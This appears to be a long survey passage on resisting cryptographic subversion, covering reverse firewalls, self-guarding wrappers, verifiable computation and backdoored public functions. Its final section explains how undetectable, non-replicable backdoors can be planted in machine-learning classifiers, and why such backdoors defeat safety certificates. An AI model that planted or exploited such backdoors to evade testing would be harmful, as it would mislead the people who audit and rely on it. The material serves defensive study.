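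Firewalls must also be stackable, meaning that the protocol still works with several in a row. Alice's employer could run one firewall, a security contractor another, and the maker of the network equipment a third. The security guarantee holds if at least one of the three firewalls, or Alice's own machine, has not been subverted.

A reverse firewall requires less trust than some other defences. The detector that Degabriele and colleagues proposed has to know the user's key, and the joining code in the watchdog model handles keys directly. But if Alice's machine is subverted, her security depends on at least one honest firewall, because a subverter who controls the machine and every firewall can send out anything.

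### Rerandomising a ciphertext

Most reverse firewalls rely on rerandomisation, which replaces the randomness in a message with fresh randomness without changing what the message means. ElGamal encryption, a relative of the ElGamal signatures that Simmons exploited, allows this. A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23:

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1.

The list repeats after these 11 values. The product of any two of them modulo 23 is also on the list, so they form a group of order 11. All calculations below are modulo 23.

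Bob chooses the secret key 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8. To encrypt the message 4, Alice's machine picks a random exponent, say 5, and sends

(2^5, 8^5 × 4) = (9, 18).

Bob raises the first number to the power of his secret key, which gives 9^3 = 16 (mod 23). He then divides the second number, 18, by 16. The answer is 4, because 16 × 4 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23.

Alice's firewall needs only Bob's public key. It picks a fresh exponent, say 4, and multiplies the first number by 2^4 = 16 and the second by 8^4 = 2:

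(9 × 16, 18 × 2) = (6, 13).

Bob now calculates 6^3 = 9 and 13/9 = 4, so he gets the same message. Alice's machine would have produced this ciphertext if it had picked the exponent 5 + 4 = 9.

The message 4 has 11 possible ciphertexts, one for each exponent from 0 to 10. If the firewall picks its own exponent at random from this range, each of the 11 is equally likely to leave the network, whichever one the machine sent. This defeats the biased-ciphertext attack, because even if a subverted program finds a ciphertext with the right secret label, the firewall replaces it with a random ciphertext of the same message. The message stays hidden from the firewall. In a group this small, anyone could find Bob's secret key by trying all 11 exponents, so real systems use groups too large to search this way.

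The subverted machine gains nothing by breaking the rules of encryption, because every pair of numbers from the list is an encryption of something. It could encrypt Alice's signing key instead of her message, in which case Bob could read the key but an eavesdropper could not. Dodis and colleagues point out that a firewall that lets Alice send Bob a message cannot fully prevent an arbitrarily subverted machine from sending him something else.

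Bob may need a firewall too, because a subverted machine could publish a public key whose secret key the subverter knows. His firewall can raise the public key to a random power. If the power is 2, Alice receives 8^2 = 18 instead of 8. She encrypts 4 under this key with the exponent 5 and gets (9, 12). When the ciphertext arrives, the firewall squares the first number, which gives 9^2 = 12, and passes (12, 12) to Bob's machine. The machine can still decrypt with its old secret key, 3, by computing 12^3 = 3 and then 12/3 = 4. The message is protected in transit because it is encrypted under 18, and the subverter knows only the secret key for 8.

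### Why hybrid encryption fails

ElGamal is slow for long messages because it applies public-key operations to the whole message. Most systems instead use hybrid encryption, in which Alice's machine picks a random symmetric key, encrypts the message with it, and uses Bob's public key only to encrypt the short symmetric key.

A firewall can rerandomise the encryption of the symmetric key, but this does not change the key itself. Dodis and colleagues describe a subverted machine that always picks a key the subverter already knows. Bob decrypts as usual and notices nothing, while the subverter reads every message.

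To stop this, the firewall would have to change the symmetric key without seeing it, then convert the encrypted message to match the new key. Dodis and colleagues show that any symmetric scheme that allows this conversion can be turned into public-key encryption. Bob encrypts a random message under a secret symmetric key and publishes the ciphertext. To send him a 0, someone picks a random change of key, converts the ciphertext to match, and sends Bob the result with a correct description of the change. To send a 1, they attach the description of a different change. Bob applies the described change to his key and reads a 0 if the converted ciphertext decrypts to his random message, or a 1 if it doesn't. Such a scheme therefore cannot be faster than public-key encryption, and speed was the only reason to use symmetric encryption.

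### Steering a shared key

In another common approach, Alice and Bob choose the symmetric key together, and the messages that determine it pass through the firewall. Diffie–Hellman key agreement works this way. In the group above, suppose Alice picks the secret exponent 3 and sends 2^3 = 8, while Bob picks 4 and sends 2^4 = 16. Each raises the other's number to their own exponent, and both get 2^12 = 2.

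Alice's firewall raises the numbers passing in both directions to the same random power, say 5. Bob receives 8^5 = 16 instead of 8, and Alice receives 16^5 = 6 instead of 16. Alice calculates 6^3 = 9 and Bob calculates 16^4 = 9, so they still agree. A subverted machine on Alice's side cannot force a key that the subverter knows, because the firewall's random power changes the key.

Bob's side is harder to protect because his machine receives Alice's number before it sends its own. As in the biased-ciphertext attack, a subverted machine can keep trying, here with new exponents, until the key begins with chosen bits. Fixing 20 bits takes about a million tries. A firewall cannot prevent this kind of manipulation, known as key control, in this protocol, because whatever number it passes to Bob's machine, Alice must end up with the key that the machine calculates from that number. According to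 Dodis and colleagues, the same problem affects any protocol in which one party knows the key while it can still influence it.

They solve it with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides a value until the sender opens it, and the sender cannot change the value in the meantime. The protocol now has three messages:

1. Bob sends a commitment to his number.
2. Alice sends her number.
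3. Bob opens the commitment.

Bob's machine has to choose its number before it sees Alice's, so it can no longer search for a convenient key. The firewall must still be able to alter Bob's number, so it needs a way to raise the committed number to a random power without opening the commitment. It also has to refresh the commitment's randomness, where Bob's machine could otherwise hide data. A variant of the Pedersen commitment allows both.

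The proof assumes decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH), which says that someone who sees 2^a and 2^b cannot efficiently tell 2^(ab) from a random member of the group. The protocol is about as efficient as those already in use, but it protects only against eavesdroppers, so an active attacker could pose as Bob.

Ordinary protocols deal with impostors by having both sides sign a record of the messages they exchanged. That does not work with a firewall, which changes the messages on purpose and leaves Alice and Bob with different records. Dodis and colleagues have them sign a value that survives the change. They use a bilinear map e, a function of two group elements for which

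e(A^α, B) = e(A, B^α).

If Alice sends A and Bob sends B, the firewall raises both numbers to a random power α and delivers A^α to Bob and B^α to Alice. Alice and Bob can each calculate the same value from the number they sent and the one they received. The firewall can calculate it too, which lets it block messages with invalid signatures. The signatures are unique, so they can't carry hidden data. The complete key agreement takes four messages and a small, fixed number of public-key operations, and Dodis and colleagues wrote that people can and should use it in practice.

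### What still gets through

The four-message protocol protects Alice only from functionality-maintaining corruption, in which the subverted machine may deviate from the specification in any way as long as the protocol still visibly works, which for sending messages means that Bob receives what Alice wrote. Dodis and colleagues argue that this restriction is mild because such corruption includes backdoored random-number generators, nearly all the attacks in earlier research and every real-world compromise they mention.

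An arbitrarily subverted machine could leak information by ceasing to communicate. In one example, it communicates normally if the first bit of Alice's bank account number is 1 and sends nothing if it is 0. To hide the difference, the firewall would have to produce messages that look as if they came from Alice. If the protocol requires her signature, the firewall cannot do this without her signing key.

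A machine with a rare trigger can also satisfy the restriction, because it still does its visible job if it misbehaves on only one input in 2^128. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give an example in which Bob is the attacker and sends Alice's machine one specific message that makes it reveal more than it should. They solve this by rerandomising incoming messages as well, so the trigger almost never reaches the machine in its original form. This protects a whole protocol in the same way that the XOR step protects a single program in the watchdog model.

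A subverted machine can also leak information after the two sides have agreed on a key. It can encrypt many different messages and send the one whose ciphertext begins with, say, a row of zeros. The deterministic encryption of Bellare and colleagues does not prevent this, because the machine chooses the message. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in their own protocols.

Bossuat, Bultel and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World*, tackled this leak. They argue that a firewall cannot stop it without knowing a key that protects the messages. In their protocol, Alice's machine and the server agree on two keys, and the firewall learns only one of them. The machine encrypts each message with the private key to get a ciphertext C, then adds an outer layer,

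H(r ‖ k) ⊕ C,

where H is a hash function, r is a random string and k is the key that the firewall also knows. The firewall removes this layer and applies a new one with a fresh r. An outsider who doesn't know k sees only random-looking data, whatever pattern C contains. A corrupt firewall still cannot read the message, because it lacks the key to the inner layer.

This firewall holds a secret, unlike the one Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz described. The server also has to take part in the new protocol, and the guarantee against leaks assumes that the server follows it. In Bossuat and colleagues' design, a subverted machine still cannot detect whether the firewall is active. Otherwise it could wait until the firewall was offline or overloaded and leak then. Their definition does not cover leaks through the number or length of messages.

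A machine could also leak information through timing, which the 2015 model does not cover. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz suggest that the firewall could forward each reply after a fixed delay to hide how long the machine took, but this would make every reply as slow as the slowest one.

### Many protocols at once

The early proofs cover one protocol in isolation, but real machines run many at once, and an attacker may be able to leak data by starting several sessions together. *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Magri and colleagues, 2022) brought reverse firewalls into the universal composability (UC) framework. In this framework, designers prove that a protocol behaves like an ideal service run by a trusted party, whatever else is running alongside it. They can then use the protocol in larger systems without proving its security again. Two earlier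 projects each had to repeat the security proof for the same subversion-resilient signatures.

Chakraborty and colleagues divide each party into a core, which holds the secrets, and a firewall. They consider subverted cores that no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones. Under the DDH assumption, they construct commitments and a protocol for several parties to toss a fair coin. They then show how to protect joint computation on private data in general.

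The commitments are large. A commitment to λ bits takes 2λ group elements, so a 128-bit string takes 256 elements, or 8 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. The scheme also needs a common reference string, a short set of public values that everyone uses. Someone who knows a hidden relation between two of these values can read the committed bits before the sender opens them. The proof uses this fact, but in practice users have to trust whoever generated the string, much as users of Dual EC had to trust whoever chose P and Q.

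The new model weakened the guarantee about corrupt firewalls. In the 2015 model, a corrupt firewall counted as part of the network because Alice's machine did not need to know it was there. In the 2022 model, the firewall sends information back to the machine. Arnold, Berndt and colleagues object in *Protection Against Subversion Corruptions via Reverse Firewalls* that an honest machine with a corrupt firewall then counts as a fully corrupt party, for which the model gives no guarantees. Installing a firewall could therefore, on paper, leave a user with fewer guarantees.

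Arnold and colleagues show that a corrupt firewall can do no more than impersonate the party behind it, and they describe ways to prevent this. Adding unique signatures creates little overhead but has to be tailored to each protocol. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a machine show that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets, are more general but add more overhead. Their model also works with existing UC proofs, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had to prove several basic theorems again.

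In exchange, they assume a more limited subversion, in which the subverted program can tamper only with its random values, not its inputs. Suppose a protocol asks a machine to commit to a random string, but the machine instead commits to the user's secret, disguised with the subverter's key. The 2022 model covers this attack, because the disguised secret looks random, but the model of Arnold and colleagues does not. They reply that no known real-world subversion has replaced an input unnoticed.

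*Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Key Exchange* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restores the original kind of firewall for protocols that agree on a key and confirm who is at the other end. This kind of firewall works without every party knowing about it. The framework also covers key control and machines that misbehave when they receive a trigger. Many researchers had thought this combination difficult in the universally composable (UC) setting.

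### Messaging and post-quantum keys

Signal is harder to protect than a single key agreement because it keeps replacing its keys throughout a conversation. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, CRYPTO 2025) presents the first secure messaging protocol with reverse firewalls. The protocol is based on Signal and adds only a constant overhead. The paper also adapts X3DH, the procedure that sets up the first key between two Signal users.

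The main new tool is a form of continuous key agreement with tamper detection. The firewall has to change the key-agreement messages, and the users must still end up with secure keys even though an attacker on the network may change the messages too. The protocol assumes functionality-maintaining corruption, so it does not cover a messaging app that leaks information by refusing to send messages.

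A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, and with it the firewalls described so far. *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* (Duverger, Fouque and colleagues, 2026; first appeared at CCS 2025) presents a replacement that uses Kyber. The firewall has to alter the ciphertexts that carry a key, but a key encapsulation mechanism whose ciphertexts anyone could alter freely would not be secure. Duverger and colleagues therefore defined a rerandomisable mechanism that is "malleable-yet-secure", and built one version from Diffie–Hellman and another from Kyber. They checked their protocol's security by hand and with CryptoVerif, a program for proving cryptographic protocols secure.

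They also lowered the firewall's goal from stopping every leak to restoring a particular property that the subversion destroyed, such as the secrecy of the key or assurance of the other party's identity. They allow for attackers who can tamper with only some components of a program, so the guarantee depends on which components the attacker subverted.

### A security token behind a browser

The best measurements come from a system closely related to the reverse firewall. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) protects the small USB tokens that people use as a second step when logging in to websites. The website sends a challenge, and the token signs it with a key that never leaves the device. A subverted token could use a key that its maker knows, or hide secrets in the randomness of its signatures. Since every message passes through the user's browser, *True2F* uses the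 browser as the firewall.

The browser and the token first create a master key together:

1. The browser picks a random number v and sends the token a commitment to it.
2. The token picks its own random number w and sends g^w, where g is the group's generator.
3. The browser reveals v. The token's secret key is v + w, and the public key is g^(v+w).

The token cannot steer the result, because it must choose w before it receives v. The browser can calculate the public key from g^w and v, but it never learns w, so it cannot calculate the secret key. For each website, the token derives a separate key from the master key and the account name. Each account has only one correct public key, and the token must prove to the browser that it has used that key. The token and browser also produce each signature jointly, which stops the token from choosing the signature's randomness. The result is an ordinary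 ECDSA signature, so websites need no changes.

Dauterman and colleagues ran the system on a token that Google employees use. They changed its firmware but not its hardware.

| Task | Standard token | True2F |
|---|---|---|
| Registering with a website | 64 milliseconds | 109 milliseconds |
| Logging in | 23 milliseconds | 57 milliseconds |

Logging in takes about two and a half times as long on the token, but the extra 34 milliseconds would be hard to notice after typing a password and pressing a button. An attacker who wants the token's keys must now compromise both the token and the user's computer.

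A subverted token can still leak a little by failing at a chosen moment. Over T logins, it can fail at one of T moments or never fail, and these T + 1 outcomes can carry about log₂(T + 1) bits. That is roughly 10 bits for 1,000 logins, provided that the user throws the token away the first time it fails. The token can also leak through the timing of its replies, although the browser could add a random delay or make every reply take a fixed time. The browser cannot stop a token from leaking through a hidden radio transmitter, or from revealing its keys to a thief who enters a secret input.

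### Why hardly anyone uses them

Arnold and colleagues write that countermeasures against subversion are not yet used in real-world systems. They mention one, nicknamed the "hash of shame", that was discussed during the standardisation of post-quantum cryptography but was not included in the final result.

Existing protocols are probably the biggest obstacle, because they are designed to reject any message altered in transit, and a reverse firewall has to alter messages. Most of the schemes above therefore need new software at both ends. Dauterman and colleagues point out that a security-conscious user can upgrade their own browser and token but not their bank's server. Someone also has to buy and maintain the firewall, and get it from a supplier the subverter does not control.

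True2F avoids most of these problems because the browser already sits between the token and the website, and the website receives the same kind of signature as before. But a user cannot adopt it alone, because the makers of the token and the browser must cooperate.

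## Self-guarding: using what was gathered while the system was honest

A reverse firewall must stay between the user and the network for as long as the user communicates. *Self-Guarding Cryptographic Protocols against Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Fischlin and Mazaheri, 2018) proposes a defence that needs no outside party but assumes that the user's program worked properly for a while before anyone subverted it. The user saves some of the program's outputs from that time and later uses them to make the subverted program harmless.

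The assumption fits software that becomes malicious through an update. Mazaheri (2020), in *Cryptographic Primitives that Resist Backdooring and Subversion*, gives the example of Juniper Networks, which announced in 2015 that someone had maliciously changed the source code of its routers' operating system in 2012. The assumption can also fit a program that has not yet received its trigger, or a device that someone tampers with in the post.

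Earlier definitions often counted a scheme as resistant if a tester could in principle detect every harmful subversion. Mazaheri objects that this does little to show that anyone will detect it in practice. Self-guarding encryption works even if nobody knows whether the program is subverted.

### Samples and a wrapper

The saved outputs are called samples, and each consists of an input and the honest program's output for it. A small piece of trusted code, the wrapper, stores them and handles everything that goes into or comes out of the program. Mazaheri defines security with a game:

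1. The user generates keys and collects samples from the honest program.
2. The subverter sees the public key, but not the samples, and supplies a replacement program.
3. The subverter attacks the wrapped scheme in an ordinary security game. The wrapper uses either the honest program or the replacement.

The scheme is self-guarding if, for every efficient subverter, the difference

(probability of winning against the replacement) − (probability of winning against the honest program)

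is negligible.

A wrapper could meet this definition by containing its own honest copy of the encryption algorithm and ignoring the program. Mazaheri rules this out, because the user would then have to write and protect a complete cryptographic program. The wrapper may only run the program as a black box and add simple operations of its own.

### Masking a message with an old ciphertext

The public-key construction works with any encryption scheme that is homomorphic, meaning that multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product of their messages. ElGamal has this property. In the small group used for reverse firewalls, the powers of 2 modulo 23, Bob's secret key is 3 and his public key is 8. Alice wants to send him the message 4.

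1. While the program is honest, the wrapper asks it to encrypt a random message, say 3. The program picks the exponent 2 and returns (2^2, 8^2 × 3) = (4, 8). The wrapper stores the 3 and the ciphertext.
2. After the subversion, the wrapper multiplies Alice's message by the stored one, 4 × 3 = 12, and asks the program to encrypt 12.
3. The subverted program picks the exponent 5 and returns (2^5, 8^5 × 12) = (9, 8).
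4. The wrapper divides this by the stored ciphertext, which gives (9/4, 8/8) = (8, 1), and sends the result.

Bob decrypts as usual. He calculates 8^3 = 6 and then 1/6 = 4, which is Alice's message.

The sample hides the message from the program, which receives 12 but was equally likely to receive any other member of the group. A trigger in Alice's message therefore has no effect. The watchdog schemes use the same step with XOR instead of multiplication, and Mazaheri credits Russell and colleagues with the inspiration.

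The sample also removes the program's control over the randomness in the ciphertext. The program chose the exponent 5, but the ciphertext that leaves the machine has the exponent 5 − 2 = 3. The 2 was random and the program has no access to it, so each of the 11 possible ciphertexts of Alice's message is equally likely to be sent. This defeats the biased-ciphertext attack, as a reverse firewall does.

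If the program returns something other than an encryption of 12, Bob gets the wrong message, but Alice's message stays secret. At worst the program reveals its whole input, 12. To get from 12 to 4 the subverter needs the mask, 3, which appears on the network only inside an honest ElGamal ciphertext. Mazaheri proves that a subverter who could still learn the message could also break the encryption scheme. The wrapper doesn't have to check the program's output, and it needs no exponentiations, which are the slow part of ElGamal.

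Each sample can safely be used for only one message. Suppose the wrapper used the mask 3 again for the message 8. The program would receive 12 the first time and 8 × 3 = 1 the second. A program that stored both values could divide the first by the second to get 12, which is also 4/8. The subverter would then know the ratio of the two messages and could work out either one from the other.

### When the program holds the key

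A symmetric encryption program has the user's key and can leak it regardless of the message, so the wrapper masks the program's output instead of its input.

In the honest phase, the wrapper has the program encrypt long random strings and stores each string with its ciphertext. To send a message later, it gets a ciphertext c from the subverted program, pads it to the length of a stored string u, and sends c ⊕ u together with the stored ciphertext of u. The recipient decrypts the ciphertext of u, uses u to recover c by XOR, and decrypts c. If the subverted program outputs the key instead of a ciphertext, an eavesdropper sees only the key XORed with a random string, which looks random.

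This works against the biased-ciphertext attack, even if the program keeps state, but it takes a lot of storage and bandwidth. The stored string must be longer than the new ciphertext. If the string has 1,024 bits and encryption adds a 128-bit IV, the longest message is 895 bits, and sending it takes 2,176 bits. To send a gigabyte after the subversion, a user has to have stored about 2.4 gigabytes of samples. Mazaheri notes that a pseudorandom function could stretch the samples, but the wrapper would then contain cryptographic code that somebody has to trust. The recipient also needs new software, which Bob does not need in the ElGamal scheme.

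The proof assumes that the subverted program always returns output in the expected format. Otherwise, the program could leak information by failing to encrypt certain messages. A machine behind a reverse firewall can leak information in a similar way, by ceasing to communicate.

Signatures need a different method, which does use the samples to detect cheating. The user creates many key pairs, say 128, and stores one random message and its signature for each. To sign a new message, the wrapper sends the signing program two strings for each key, in random order. One is the stored message, and the other is the stored message XORed with a combination of the new message and the stored signature. Both look random, so a program that gives a false signature on one of them has a 1/2 chance of picking the stored message. If it does, the wrapper detects the error and stops signing for good. The chance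 of cheating under all 128 keys undetected is 2^-128. At least one key therefore produces only honest signatures, and a forger would have to forge under that key too.

The wrapper can reuse these samples indefinitely only if the subverted program has no memory. A program with memory would recognise the repeated stored message, sign it correctly and misbehave on the other string. The finished signature also contains the stored messages, so a subverter who could send out another update after seeing one signature could build those messages into the program. Unlike Ateniese, Magri and Venturi's definition, Mazaheri's excludes this, because the subverter supplies the replacement program before seeing any signatures.

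With 128 keys, one signature takes 256 calls to the signing program. If each underlying signature is an ordinary 256-byte RSA signature on a 256-bit hash, the full signature is about 100 kilobytes.

| Scheme | Subverted program may keep state | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Yes | One message per sample |
| Symmetric encryption | Yes | One short message per sample |
| Signatures | No | Unlimited |

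When an encryption wrapper runs out of samples, it returns an error and sends nothing more. The user needs another honest phase to collect new ones. Rerandomising old ElGamal samples would let the wrapper run forever, but Mazaheri rejects this as practically the same as writing one's own encryption program. The thesis leaves open whether a wrapper could reuse its samples after a reboot if the subverted program keeps its records only in memory that the reboot erases.

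### Proofs instead of samples

Friolo, Reale and Venturi (2026), in *Self-Guarding Arbitrary Cryptographic Primitives and 2PC Protocols*, remove the limit with a universal self-guarder that needs a single trusted setup and then works for any number of executions. It applies to any cryptographic algorithm and to any protocol in which two parties compute a result together. A compiler adds verifiable computation, so the implementation has to prove that it computed correctly. A wrapper can keep checking these proofs with the same setup, whereas a mask can be used only once.

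*Trinocchio* (Schoenmakers, Veeningen and de Vreede, 2016) describes verifiable computation, in which a client gives a task to a worker, who returns the result with a cryptographic proof that it is correct. The client can check the proof faster than it could do the task.

Checking a result can take less computation than producing it, as matrix multiplication shows. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B by the school method takes a billion multiplications. A client who receives a supposed product C can pick a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes at most three million. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. Twenty rounds, each with a new v, reduce that to about one in a million and take at most 60 million multiplications. General-purpose systems extend the idea to other programs by breaking them into simple arithmetic steps and using random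 checks that would almost certainly detect an error in any step.

A proof of correct computation does not by itself stop the biased-ciphertext attack, because every ciphertext it produces is a correct encryption. The encryption's random coins must also be determined by something the program cannot influence. If the proof leaves the machine, it could also carry stolen data.

In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) divide the computation into the prover's work, the verifier's work and the preparation beforehand, and criticise earlier studies for leaving out one or another of these. The preparation can take a lot of computation, but *Interactive Verifiable Polynomial Evaluation* (2019) treats it as negligible because users spread it over many runs, which is reasonable for a program that encrypts all day. Many efficient proof systems also need honestly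 generated public parameters, since whoever corrupts them can prove false results. An honest first phase is a natural time to create them.

This overhead is easiest to justify when the trusted machine is much slower than the untrusted one. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a buyer who can get a fast chip from an untrusted manufacturer or a trusted chip that may be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive. In its design, the fast chip proves its results to the trusted one. A Cryptech mailing-list announcement of the work, also titled *Verifiable ASICs*, says that for some real computations this used fewer resources than running them on the trusted chip alone.

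Encrypting a short message is already quick, so proofs are unlikely to save time there. Their advantage is that one checker works for every algorithm, and they don't use up a stock of samples. But the user has to trust the proof checker, which is much more complicated than the XOR in the 2018 scheme. Friolo and colleagues prove security only in the stand-alone setting, where nothing else runs alongside the protocol, which is a weaker guarantee than universal composability.

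One less demanding use of proofs also protects against less. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron, 2026) gives a way to prove that a finished program came from a particular source code. Ron tested the method on files from libsodium, a cryptographic library, and it blocked every attempt to substitute the compiler or tamper with the source. Such a proof would expose an update built from altered code, but it cannot help if the subversion is in the source that everyone agreed on.

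*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) saves money by checking only a small share of the requests that customers send to a commercial language model. This is enough to catch a provider who regularly substitutes a cheaper model. If 1% of requests are checked, a provider who cheats 1,000 times has about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection, while one who cheats once has a 99% chance. A provider who faithfully ran a backdoored model would pass every check.

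### An honest past, a tester or an intermediary

Bemmann and colleagues consider the main defences incomparable because each rests on a different assumption, and they advise choosing between them case by case. Watchdogs need tests that are good enough to detect the subversion. Reverse firewalls need at least one firewall to be honest if the machine is not. Self-guarding needs samples collected before the subversion.

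Users may have no way of knowing when the honest phase ended. People who bought a Juniper router after the 2012 change never had one. A watchdog could test the program before the user collects samples, but would miss a time bomb, an idea that Bemmann and colleagues trace to Fischlin and Mazaheri. Self-guarding can neutralise a time bomb that only counts its uses before turning malicious, but it fails against one that also records the samples while still behaving well, because that program will know the masks. Mazaheri argues that stealing samples would require attacking each user individually, which is much harder on a large scale than sending everyone the same bad update.

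Samples also work only with the keys users had in the honest phase. Alice cannot use a ciphertext made for Bob to write to Carol, whom she met after the update. Protocols such as Signal replace their keys constantly, and each new key would need its own samples. A reverse firewall avoids this problem because it produces fresh randomness whenever it needs it. Mazaheri concedes that reverse firewalls currently perform better for most tasks, but sees an advantage for self-guarding in symmetric encryption and hardware tokens.

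One such token is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a device whose microscopic irregularities determine its response to each input. Alice can measure the response to a random input, post the device to Bob, and tell him the input once the device arrives, so that both can derive a key from the response. A watchdog would have no specification to compare the device with. In one earlier protocol, Bob tested the device on one input and derived the key from its response to another. An attacker could enclose the device in a second one that returned either the true response or all zeros, at random. With probability 1/4, it would pass the test and then give Bob a key of all zeros.

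Mazaheri's protocol derives the test value and the key from the same response, using hash functions that Alice picks at random and reveals only after Bob has the device. A false response then almost never passes the test. Each key uses up one response that Alice measured before she handed over the device, and the attacker must not get the device again after she reveals the inputs.

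## From public functions to AI models: backdoors only their maker can use

Most of the attacks described so far steal a secret from a program that needs one, but many cryptographic programs hold no secret. A hash function, which condenses data into a short string, gives everyone the same result, and anyone can check whether a signature is valid. *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, by Bellare and colleagues, studies what a subverter could gain by replacing such a program. The replacement can give wrong answers on inputs that only the subverter knows how to make.

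### Three goals

Let f be the honest function and f′ the one that replaces it. The subverter keeps a secret exploit algorithm, which produces the inputs on which f′ misbehaves. Bellare and colleagues define three goals:

1. Utility. Whatever output the subverter wants, the exploit algorithm can find an input for which f′ returns it. The input must also meet a constraint, such as ending in a particular string.
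2. Undetectability. A tester who can only run the function cannot tell f′ from f.
3. Exclusivity. Nobody except the subverter can find an input on which f and f′ differ.

Whether the attack is useful often depends on the constraint. Suppose a server stores a random string, called a salt, for each user, along with the hash of the user's password followed by that salt. At login, the server adds the salt to the end of whatever the visitor typed, hashes the result and compares it with the stored hash. A subverter who knows both stored values can log in as that user without knowing the password, but only with an input that has the stored hash and ends in the salt.

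An opponent in the exclusivity game has the full code of f and f′ and can ask for exploit inputs for any outputs and constraints. They win if they find one further input on which the two functions differ. Bellare and colleagues have in mind a government that wants to use a backdoor but stop other governments from using it.

### Why exclusivity implies undetectability

Suppose a tester can tell f from f′ just by running whichever one they have. At some point they must try an input on which the two differ, because until then every answer would be the same for both. Someone with the code of both functions could follow the tester's method, compare f and f′ on each input, and win the exclusivity game with the first input on which they differ.

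If the tester finds such an input with probability p, they guess correctly with probability at most 1/2 + p. Their detection advantage is therefore at most

2 × (1/2 + p) − 1 = 2p.

If nobody has more than a 2^-100 chance of finding a differing input, no black-box tester has an advantage above 2^-99.

A backdoor can be undetectable without being exclusive. If a function misbehaves on any input beginning with a secret password, testers won't detect the backdoor because they won't guess the password. But anyone who sees the subverter use the password once can reuse it.

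Someone who reads the code can still find a backdoor that only its maker can use. In Bellare and colleagues' construction, f′ contains the public key of a signature scheme, which an ordinary hash function does not need. The reader learns that something is wrong but cannot exploit the backdoor, like the engineer who opens Young and Yung's sealed device. These definitions, like earlier ones, leave out timing, but Bellare and colleagues point out that the delay from checking a signature may go unnoticed in a slower program, such as one that validates certificates.

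### Hash functions and signature checks

Bellare and colleagues prove that a subverter can achieve all three goals for any public function if the constraint leaves enough room in the input for a signature. Anyone who broke exclusivity could also forge signatures, so exclusivity holds as long as the signature scheme is secure.

A good hash function is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Earlier backdoored hash functions let their maker find collisions, but with little control over the contents of the colliding inputs. In Bellare and colleagues' design, the maker can choose most of the content. The function remains collision-resistant for everyone else, even after they see the maker's colliding inputs.

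Someone who subverts a signature check can forge a signature that passes for any message under any public key. This works even if the signature scheme is deterministic or has unique signatures. The theorem of Ateniese and colleagues on unique signatures does not apply here, because it assumes that the check has not been subverted. A browser with the subverted check could accept a forged certificate for any website.

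The same construction applies to programs that check proofs of correct computation. A subverter could then produce an accepted proof of any statement, even a false one. This would defeat the universal self-guarding scheme of Friolo and colleagues, which relies on such a checker.

### From functions to models

Bellare and colleagues credit the use of signatures to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide whether to approve loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest company could build in a backdoor and sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

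Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor as two algorithms. One trains the model and also produces a secret backdoor key. The other takes the key and any input, and returns a slightly altered input for which the model gives the opposite answer.

Undetectability is defined by comparison with honest training. Training involves random choices, so two honest runs on the same data generally give different models. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare the probability distribution of models from honest training with that of models from the backdooring algorithm. As in the detection game for ASAs, a tester receives a model from one of the two sources and has to guess which. The guarantee is black-box if the tester can only query the model, and white-box if the tester has its complete description, including all its weights (the numbers that training sets).

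The counterpart of exclusivity for AI models is non-replicability. It is defined by comparing two observers, one who has the model and can request backdoored versions of any inputs, and another who has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first observer is practically no better than the second at producing new inputs that fool the model. The definition has to be comparative because many models already have adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool the model even without a backdoor.

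### What the 2022 theorems guarantee

The paper has two main theorems, with different strengths.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any classifier | Networks trained with random Fourier features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| What the tester may see | Answers to queries | Weights and training data |
| Can an observer reuse the backdoor? | No | Yes, after seeing one example |

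The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, since secure signatures would be impossible without them. Under the same assumption, even someone who has the weights cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so the two models are equally accurate on ordinary data. But that person may still be able to tell from the weights that the model has a backdoor.

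Random Fourier features are a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the later weights. The lattice problems in the assumption involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Much of post-quantum cryptography depends on the same kind of problem, so an efficient test for the backdoor would also threaten encryption schemes that people are now adopting.

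The company can plant the white-box backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. It can run the bank's chosen algorithm on the bank's own data, and could even prove that it did so. The model may still have a backdoor unless the bank also knows that no one tampered with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random ReLU networks, another kind of single-layer network, under a different assumption.

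Both theorems limit what a safety certificate can establish. Suppose there were a training method whose models had no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from these, but in which every input has an adversarial example. An efficient test that certified the honestly trained models as robust would therefore certify the dishonest trainer's model too.

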